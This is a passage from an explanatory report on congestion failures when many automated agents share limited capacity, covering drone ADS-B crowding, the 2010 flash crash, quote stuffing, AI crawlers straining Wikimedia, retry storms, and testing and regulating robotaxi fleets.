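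| Other transmitters in range | Messages that avoid overlap | Average gap between received positions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 0.55 s |
| 500 | 62% | 0.8 s |
| 1,000 | 38% | 1.3 s |
| 2,500 | 9% | 5.5 s |

If 2,000 drones joined 500 aircraft on this frequency, the gap would grow from under a second to more than five seconds. A light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers 330 metres in that time. These figures are simple calculations rather than measurements. The table overstates the gap because it ignores capture, but understates it because it leaves out the replies that aircraft transponders send to radar on 1090 MHz.

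The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted transmitters on small drones before they could cause such crowding. Its rule, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.53 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out prohibition*, forbids flying a small drone with ADS-B Out transmitting unless the agency has authorized it. A matching rule covers transponders. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.52 ATC transponder equipment prohibition* quotes the FAA's concern that a proliferation of transmitters on drones could make flying less safe for crewed aircraft.

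The ban on transmitting ADS-B Out depends on the kind of flight. According to a footnote in the Federal Register (2023), unmanned aircraft operating under a flight plan must carry ADS-B Out and broadcast. Other small drones generally must instead identify themselves with a short-range signal that ordinary phones can pick up, under the FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). This keeps them off the aviation frequencies, but a pilot's ADS-B display will not show them. Drones under the ban can still listen for aircraft and get out of their way.

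Besides radio capacity, each ADS-B transmitter needs a 24-bit address, and only about 16.8 million of these exist for the whole world. According to a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, the FAA concluded from its growth projections that there would not be enough for all the small drones it expected. NASA and the research organization MITRE separately analyzed the radio load that drones would create, according to the same paper. Both assumed transmitters on 978 MHz, so their analyses don't show how many drones 1090 MHz could carry. The aircraft records are evidence of a precaution and include no logged case of drones blocking an airliner's signal.

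### Late prices on 6 May 2010

Market records come closer to documenting harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. In September 2010, the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash.

Their account begins with a large automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

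US exchanges send their quotes to a shared, consolidated feed, and many also sell a faster direct feed. That afternoon, quotes for many shares on the New York Stock Exchange reached the consolidated feed more than ten seconds late, so a firm that compared the two feeds saw different prices. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee quotes the regulators' finding that trading firms named data integrity as their "number one concern" and had systems that automatically stopped trading when data looked suspect.

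It is sensible for a firm to stop trading when it cannot trust the prices it receives. But if many firms stop at once, few buyers remain, and the next sale moves the price further. Waymo's rule for dark traffic signals caused trouble in a similar way.

The regulators nevertheless concluded that late data had not caused the extreme price swings. Falling prices also set off automated stops, so a firm might well have withdrawn even if every quote had arrived on time. The delays seem to have been one more reason for traders to leave a market that was already collapsing.

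In September 2012 the SEC fined the New York Stock Exchange $5 million for giving certain customers an improper head start on trading information (NYU, *New York Stock Exchange LLC*, 2012). A trader with a faster private feed can gain when other traders' information is out of date, so delaying everyone equally would have been less valuable to any of them. Traders differ in this from cars, which gain nothing when a neighbouring car's information is out of date.

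### Stocks that share a data channel

If old information can be profitable, a trader might deliberately slow the shared channel by placing and immediately cancelling large numbers of orders, a practice called quote stuffing. In *The Externalities of High Frequency Trading*, Ye, Yao and Gai (2019) looked for signs of it in a natural experiment that Nasdaq had created by accident.

Nasdaq split its message traffic across six data channels by the first letter of each stock's ticker symbol. One channel carried stocks from A to B, another carried C to D, and the last carried S to Z. Companies don't choose their tickers with these channels in mind, so two stocks on the same channel should have little else in common. If their message traffic rises and falls together, the channel may be the reason.

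The study covered 2,377 stocks over 55 trading days from 19 March to 7 June 2010, a period that includes the crash. For each minute t, the researchers counted the messages about stock i, f_i, about all other stocks on channel j, c_j, and about the whole market, m. The first of two regressions removes whatever the channel has in common with the market:

c_j(t) = a + b·m(t) + e_j(t).

The remainder, e_j, is traffic peculiar to that channel. The second regression asks whether it helps to predict the traffic of a single stock:

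f_i(t) = α + β·m(t) + γ·e_j(t) + error.

A positive γ means that the stock gets busier when its channel does, beyond what the market explains. As a check, the researchers ran the regression for each stock against the five channels it did not use. They found abnormally strong links within channels. Two further tests supported this finding, one comparing stocks on either side of an alphabetical boundary and one following stocks that changed channel.

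The blog post *Know Thy Model* disputes the regression, using random message counts generated for 396 imaginary stocks on each of six channels. When every stock had the same average traffic, no channel effect appeared. When a few stocks on each channel were ten times as busy as the rest, and the set of busy stocks changed from day to day, the regression gave positive values of about the size Ye and colleagues had found, although the simulated data contained no quote stuffing. The post also objects that the counts include orders that led to trades, whereas quote stuffing involves orders that do not.

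However, the random data may already contain the link that the regression finds. According to the post, the number of extra busy stocks is drawn at random, from 1 to 30 in one test. If each channel gets its own draw, many of its stocks are busy together on a day when it draws 30 and few are when it draws 1, which would create that link. If each stock had become busy independently of the others, γ should not have been positive.

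So the objection works only if real stocks with neighbouring letters tend to become busy together for some reason other than the channel. This can happen with two classes of shares in the same company, which respond to the same news and usually have tickers that begin alike. The post re-creates only the regression, and the objection is harder to apply to a stock that changes channel.

The evidence that traders intended to slow their rivals is weaker. If a channel slows down for an innocent reason, trading programs may cancel orders they can no longer price properly. Those cancellations add traffic to the same channel, so traffic in the stocks that share it could rise together without any such intent. The tests also measure only how traffic is linked, so they don't show how late anyone's prices were.

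Gao and Mizrach (2017), in *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality*, measured delay. They counted an episode of quote stuffing whenever fast cancellations in a stock reached at least 500 in a minute and were 30 standard deviations above the average for the same minute over the previous 22 days. They excluded stocks with Reuters news that day, the day before or the day after. Episodes peaked in 2011 at 917 a day, across 273 ticker symbols. From 2013 to 2016, they were at about 30% of the 2008 level of 673 a day.

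Between 2015 and 2016, every 80,210 additional Nasdaq messages were associated with one more millisecond of delay on the shared price feed. In a stock targeted by quote stuffing, 268 fast cancellations were enough for the same delay, so each cancellation slowed that stock's prices about 300 times as much as an average message did.

A millisecond matters to programs that compete over microseconds, though not to most investors. Gao and Mizrach mention that the SEC fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million in January 2017. The trading firm's strategy exploited differences between the shared feed and the exchanges' direct feeds.

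They also found that markets worked less well after an episode. They compared the next minute with the same minute on the previous day:

| Measure | Previous day | After an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Price range within the minute, Nasdaq, 90th percentile | 0.43% | 1.11% |
| The same on the New York Stock Exchange | 0.32% | 0.55% |
| Typical gap between buying and selling price, Nasdaq | 0.20% | 0.23% |

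This comparison cannot separate cause from effect, because a large order that never made the news could both unsettle prices and lead programs to cancel thousands of quotes. The feed delays are better evidence of an externality, because in a queue one program's messages would directly hold up another's.

### Crawlers on public websites

Developers of AI models collect training data with crawlers, programs that visit a website page by page and copy what they find. The site pays for the traffic. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth Wikipedia's operator used for downloads of images, videos and other files had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of bots.

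Bots cost more per page than people do because of how the site stores its pages. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, the site has two primary data centres and five caching centres, which keep copies of popular pages closer to readers. People tend to read what others are reading, so a nearby cache can often serve them. A crawler that copies everything mostly requests pages nobody has read lately, which the primary centres have to supply.

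Mueller and colleagues report that bots made about 35% of page views but generated at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Per page view, bots generated at least 3.4 times as much of this traffic as human readers did.

Readers were affected when a peak in traffic came on top of this higher base. After former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the site could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Crawlers had already used up part of the spare capacity that would normally have absorbed the peak, though they did not cause it.

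Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which crawlers competing for training data accidentally took down small code-hosting sites with traffic that looked like a deliberate attack. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes that May, which cost the site more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler fetch the same files repeatedly. This was a malfunction rather than strategic behaviour, and a limit in the crawler's own code would have prevented it.

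Site operators respond by restricting access, and the restrictions also affect human visitors. In March 2025 the news site LibreNews collected several examples from free-software projects. GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, installed a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can reach the project's code site. Of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, about 3% got through. Some people who opened a link on a phone had to wait a minute or two while the phone solved the puzzle. An administrator at Fedora, another Linux project, temporarily blocked all of Brazil because so many of the crawlers' addresses were there.

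Site operators would rather limit each crawler separately, but crawlers can spread their requests over thousands of addresses, so that each address looks like an ordinary reader. A limit strict enough to restrain these crawlers also restricts readers. Wikimedia's engineers block the worst offenders by hand, which Mueller and colleagues describe as a constant disruption.

These counts combine very different programs. Wikimedia's figures cover bots in general, including search engines, and don't distinguish a crawler that collects training data from an assistant that fetches one page for a user. The assistant's request replaces a human visit and may deserve the same access, but a puzzle or a country-wide block applies equally to both.

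### How a retry storm outlasts its cause

A program that gets no response usually resends its request. This is harmless if one message in a thousand is lost, but during an overload the repeated requests can keep a service down long after the original fault has ended.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each user's program waits one second for an answer, then tries again, up to four attempts in all. The service handles requests in order of arrival. Now a fault stops it for ten seconds:

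1. Nobody gets an answer, so every program repeats its request each second. After three seconds, requests arrive at 3,200 a second, four times the normal rate.
2. By the time the fault ends, 27,200 requests are waiting, which is 27 seconds of work.
3. The service starts on the oldest requests. The programs that sent them gave up long ago, so all of this work is wasted.
4. New users also wait more than a second, so they send all four of their attempts too. Requests keep arriving at 3,200 a second, the service clears 1,000, and the queue grows by 2,200 every second.

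The fault is over and the number of users has not changed, but the service never recovers without help because it uses all its capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for. The same capacity was previously ample for 800 useful requests a second.

Amazon documented a case of this kind that occurred in its cloud database DynamoDB on 20 September 2015, though none of the programs involved was an AI agent. The servers that stored customers' data regularly requested a list of the parts they were responsible for from a central service. A server that didn't receive its list within a time limit stopped serving customers and sent another request. The lists had been growing for months, and some already took almost the full time limit to prepare.

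At 2:19 am a brief network fault made many servers send requests to the central service at once. The service slowed down, requests timed out and the servers repeated them. Servers unaffected by the fault then failed their routine checks and began sending repeated requests too. By 2:37 am about 55% of customers' requests were failing. Amazon's engineers tried to add capacity, but the central service was too busy to accept their commands. At 5:06 am they paused requests to the service, which let them add the capacity, and by 7:10 am most customers could work normally again.

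A brief network fault triggered almost five hours of disruption. Load sustained the failure, and reducing the load ended it. Amazon later planned to have its servers send requests less often and wait longer for a response.

Engineers have several standard defences. In the invented example, they would work as follows after the ten-second fault:

| Rule | Time until new users get answers within a second |
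|---|---|
| Up to three retries per request | Never |
| Retries limited to 10% of new requests | About 65 s |
| No retries | About 35 s |
| Three retries, but the service discards requests older than a second | Under 10 s |

The last rule is a form of load shedding, which means refusing some work so that the rest succeeds. It works best here because the service no longer spends time on abandoned requests. The service answers 1,000 live requests a second, more than the 800 new ones, so the excess soon disappears. Some users still get no answer in those ten seconds. If the service can tell urgent requests from routine ones, it would be better to refuse the routine ones first.

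Another common defence is to make each program wait longer after each failure, such as one second, then two, then four, with some randomness so that programs do not all retry at the same instant. Wi-Fi does much the same. The method works well for a fixed group of programs, such as Amazon's storage servers, because if each waits twice as long before retrying, the group sends half as many repeats.

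Growing delays between retries work less well when new users keep arriving. In the example, 800 people a second would still make four attempts each, only later, so the load would eventually climb back to 3,200 attempts a second. The delays help if the queue has time to clear before the retries arrive. A public service therefore needs to combine growing delays with a limit on retries or with load shedding.

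### Limits on shared computing

Language-model agents are especially likely to retry, because one task can take many calls. If an agent needs 50 calls to fix a bug and the service refuses 1% of calls, the task would fail about 39% of the time without retries (1 − 0.99^50). Developers therefore have good reason to build in retries, but these retries multiply the load when refusals become common.

Willis and colleagues describe a possible situation in which many assistants, each working for a different user, call the same rate-limited service. The assistants are anonymous to each other and can't negotiate. If too many of them use it heavily, the service slows everyone down. The researchers' experiment with shared resources, described earlier, was a laboratory game and not a record of such a service.

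Model providers do ration their computing power, however. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, on top of an existing limit that reset every five hours. The company said some people were running the agent continuously, and it expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. A few heavy users could take a large part of a service that most people used lightly, as a few crawlers can on a small website. The announcement is the company's explanation of its own policy, and it gave no figures for delays to other subscribers.

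A quota of this kind protects light users from heavy ones, but it does not depend on how busy the service is. An agent working at four in the morning uses up its weekly allowance as fast as one working at the busiest hour, even though the capacity it uses might otherwise be idle. The five-hour limit does more to spread the load over the day. If every allowance were renewed at midnight on Sunday, all the agents that had run out would resume in the same minute, causing a surge in demand. Giving each user a different reset time avoids this without reducing capacity.

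## Why tests of a single agent miss these failures

Suppose a company tests one driverless car at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The car asks a remote assistant for confirmation, gets an answer within seconds and drives on, so it passes the test. Ten assistants are on duty, so the capacity-to-population ratio (C/N) is 10. In service, the same ten might support 800 cars, a ratio of 0.0125.

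How long the car waits for help depends on how many other cars request help at the same time. That number depends on the size of the fleet and the timing of its requests, which are not properties of the car under test. A test without other cars therefore measures the wait accurately only for an idle service and provides no evidence about the wait when the service is busy.

Testing a single car may not show which of two designs is better for the fleet. If cars of one design request help at every dark traffic signal and cars of the other at one in ten, a car of either design will cross a junction within seconds when tested alone. But 800 cars of the first design would make ten times as many requests as 800 of the second.

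Testers can learn more from a lone car by recording how often it asks for help, or by withholding the answer for twenty minutes to see whether it pulls over or blocks the lane. These tests show how much load each car adds and how much harm a long wait would do, but not how often long waits would occur.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI systems in general, warning that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. They describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents, each group running on a single model, played a cooperation game, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often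 fell below 60%, although the three models had similar capabilities at the start. Those models are long out of date, but the differences between the groups would have been hard to predict from tests of individual capability.

### Requests that arrive together

If each of the 800 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, independently of the others, the fleet makes 8 requests a minute on average and exceeds 17 only about twice a day. Ten assistants who each take half a minute per answer can handle 20 requests a minute, which is normally enough. But if a power cut makes half the cars ask at once, the assistants need 20 minutes to answer all 400, even though each car has asked only once, as its designers intended.

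Much weaker correlations between cars' requests matter too. By the formula used earlier for the bar problem, a correlation of 0.01 between any two cars' requests multiplies the variance by 1 + 799 × 0.01, or about 9, which triples the standard deviation from 2.8 requests a minute to 8.4. Someone watching only two cars would need about a month of continuous observation to detect that correlation.

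Correlation also takes away an advantage of large fleets, their steadier demand. When requests are independent, making a fleet ten times as large reduces the standard deviation of demand from 35% of the average to 11%. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 100% of the average however large the fleet becomes.

Cars with identical software are more likely to ask for help at the same time, because they respond to the same event in the same way. If half the cars in the example came from a maker whose software did not ask for help at dark signals, the power cut would produce about 200 requests instead of 400. Hammond and colleagues expect a few similar models to power many AI agents, which would then share weaknesses. They suggest using a wider range of models, watching for correlated behaviour and releasing updates gradually. But variety does not always help. A flooded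 street can stop every maker's cars, and in the capacity games described earlier, varied agents that learned did better than coin-flipping only when C/N was above about 0.5.

### What ordinary load testing covers

Software engineers already test services by sending artificial requests at a rising rate until responses slow down. When one owner controls everything and knows the demand, the failures described here mostly call for better use of this method rather than a new kind of test. A robotaxi company, for example, knows how many cars it has, writes the rule that makes them ask for help and employs the people who answer. It can simulate half its fleet asking at once and count the waiting cars before any real blackout.

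Load tests are less reliable when agents adapt, because the test sends requests at a rate set by the tester, while real agents react to delays. In the earlier retry example, a load test that kept sending requests at the usual rate would show the service recovering about 35 seconds after the fault, but the service would never recover with real programs that each retry three times.

Language-model agents are even harder to imitate with artificial requests. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, guidance from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent may behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction. They also treat an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as effectively a different agent. Updating an agent may therefore make a load test based on last month's demand out of date.

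When many owners share a resource, nobody can run everyone's agents. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may need to test their systems together but might refuse for commercial reasons. They suggest that governments could help organize such tests, for example through AI safety institutes. The Gradient Institute's guidance covers only agents controlled by a single organization and leaves agents with competing owners for later work.

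Load testers also need to know how much demand to test for. In August 2026, Waymo won approval to expand in Los Angeles and the Bay Area and to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego in future, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, expects several more companies to run driverless cars. A company can plan for its own growth, but it cannot know how many of its rivals' cars will use the same mobile network or need the same tow trucks.

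### Ways of testing a population

Testers can put many agents under pressure in several ways, and each catches different problems.

| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded demand with more agents | The density at which a channel or service fills up | Changes in behaviour during a shortage | Eight radio units that imitated 24 cars using data from one motorway drive |
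| Imitate many devices with a few | Collisions and faults in real equipment | Differences between devices that should have separate antennas | CAMP's 50 pods, which sent as much as 250 cars |
| Mix agents from different makers | Rules that clash or take too much | The effect of makers who stay away | DARPA's contest between separately built radio networks |
| Cut capacity during a run | Oscillation, retry storms and slow recovery | Shortages that nobody thought to simulate | The shrinking radio band in the same contest |
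| Rehearse an emergency with city services | Jammed hotlines and unclear responsibilities | The load from a full fleet, unless the exercise simulates it | San Francisco's proposal to state regulators |

When testers imitate many cars by playing copies of one recording, their choice of start times determines how much of the demand coincides. If 24 imitation cars start the recording at the same moment, they all brake together, while random start times make their messages nearly independent. Real traffic probably lies in between, so it makes sense to test both.

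For mixed tests, Hammond and colleagues recommend a varied set of partners, because an agent that does well among others with similar aims may fail against hostile ones. They add that many theoretical results about whether learning agents converge assume that all the agents learn in much the same way.

Reid and colleagues recommend adding agents to a simulation until its behaviour changes abruptly. They also recommend deliberately causing failures of communication or software tools. Waiting for a failure to occur by chance takes too long. If a city-wide blackout happens once a year, a simulation of 100 random days has only a 24% chance of including one.

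To find out what causes a collective failure, testers can change one condition at a time. Huang and colleagues repeated each of their language-model experiments with the same agent roles and prompts, varying only features of the interaction, such as who could communicate with whom. They concluded that safeguards on individual agents were not enough to prevent the failures. A capacity test could similarly keep the same agents and vary only C or N.

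Rehearsals involve people and telephone lines that software tests usually leave out. During San Francisco's December blackout, the city sent driverless-car companies two messages, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm, telling them to avoid the area of a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo car still blocked one of the units heading to the fire. Dispatchers called the company's hotline at 5:43, and one was still on hold ten minutes later, according to SFMTA. A rehearsal in which several dispatchers called at once might have exposed the shortage of hotline staff.

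Tests with a full fleet are expensive, but a smaller test can make everyday service look far too slow, even if its results for a surge are accurate. Suppose the company tests 80 cars with one assistant, which keeps C/N at 0.0125. If half the cars ask at once, answering them all takes 20 minutes, just as it does with 800 cars and ten assistants. On an ordinary day, however, the average wait would be 20 seconds in the small test and only 0.04 seconds in the full fleet, because any of the ten assistants can take the next request. These averages assume that requests arrive at random and that answer times follow an exponential distribution.

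Pilot programmes tend to understate waiting times. If the company starts with 50 cars and all ten assistants, the last car will wait only about a minute even if half the cars ask for help at once. Reid and colleagues also warn that pilots may have more human oversight than the full deployment, which can hide coordination problems.

### What to measure

An average can hide the failure completely. On the day of the power cut in the example, the fleet makes nearly 12,000 requests and the average wait is about half a minute, but some cars wait 20 minutes. A test should therefore report the result for the worst-served agent. It should also follow each agent through the whole run, because in one of the language-model games described earlier, three agents got nothing in 100 rounds.

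Testers should report the age of information as well as the share of messages delivered when agents depend on messages. Information can be much fresher when messages arrive more evenly, even if the number that arrive hardly changes, as in CAMP's most crowded trials.

Tests should measure recovery time from the end of the fault to the return of normal service. If a test stops when the fault ends, a service that recovers in 35 seconds could look the same as one that never recovers.

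The most informative result is how performance changes as N grows. The table continues the example, always with ten assistants.

| Cars | Average wait on an ordinary day | Longest wait if half the cars ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.04 s | 20 min |
| 1,200 | 0.8 s | 30 min |
| 1,600 | 6 s | 40 min |
| 1,900 | 50 s | 48 min |

The average wait rises by less than a second when the fleet grows from 800 cars to 1,200, but by 44 seconds when it grows from 1,600 to 1,900. At 2,000 cars, requests arrive as fast as ten people can answer them. A company that tested only fleets of 800 and 1,200 cars would have little warning of these longer waits. The surge column shows a serious problem even at 800 cars, when everyday service is nearly perfect.

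Reid and colleagues suggest comparing these results with a single agent's performance, a human team's performance, the best possible result and the system's own past record. The test of a lone car is useful here because it shows how much of the full fleet's delay comes from sharing.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor when the simulation is less realistic. This is a sensible precaution for failures that the simulation produces, but if a failure never appears in the simulation, its estimated rate stays at zero whatever the factor.

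### Proposals and new rules

Hammond and colleagues call for tests with many agents and for studies of how well those tests match real deployments. They also suggest that, in safety-critical areas, regulators could require automatic pauses when behaviour crosses a threshold, prevent agents from all updating at once, or limit how many agents interact, perhaps with something like a congestion charge.

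The Gradient Institute's guidance, which the Australian government supported, is sound but voluntary. It recommends testing in four stages: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the organization should find out why before going further.

In its February 2026 filing, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of a company's driverless fleet and the area it serves. Companies would consult local agencies on the plans and update them as their fleets or service areas grew. They would also test the plans in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an emergency, and on the road if an agency asked. SFMTA says companies have cooperated best while a permit decision was pending, which is a good reason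 to make these exercises mandatory.

California has since acted, mainly by penalizing obstruction. Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue traffic citations to the manufacturers of driverless cars and sets rules for emergency geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of a marked area (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Senate Bill 1246 fines companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The fines can reach $10,000, and requirements for remote drivers and local support staff take effect in 2028 (IBTimes UK, 2026, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*).

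Fines give companies a reason to prepare, but the 30-minute threshold is high. With 800 cars in the example, no car waits that long, so even a car that held up an ambulance for 19 minutes would not exceed the limit. With 1,600 cars, a quarter of the 800 waiting cars would exceed it, though only those that blocked first responders could lead to a fine.

According to CalMatters, the bill would also require manufacturers to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions. To meet such a requirement, a company has to estimate how many cars might need help at once, which tests of a single car cannot show. But more communications capacity does not add human assistants, and ten assistants would still take 20 minutes to clear 400 open connections.

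An earlier version of the bill went further and required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In the example, that would mean 267 assistants for 800 cars. No car would wait more than about half a minute after the power cut, but on an ordinary day only four assistants would be busy at a time. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio ignored how often cars ask for help per hour, trip or mile. That criticism is fair, but a staffing rule based on average requests would also have missed the surge. Regulators could instead set a maximum wait during a simulated blackout and let each company decide whether to meet it with more staff, fewer requests or cars that can clear a junction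 unaided.
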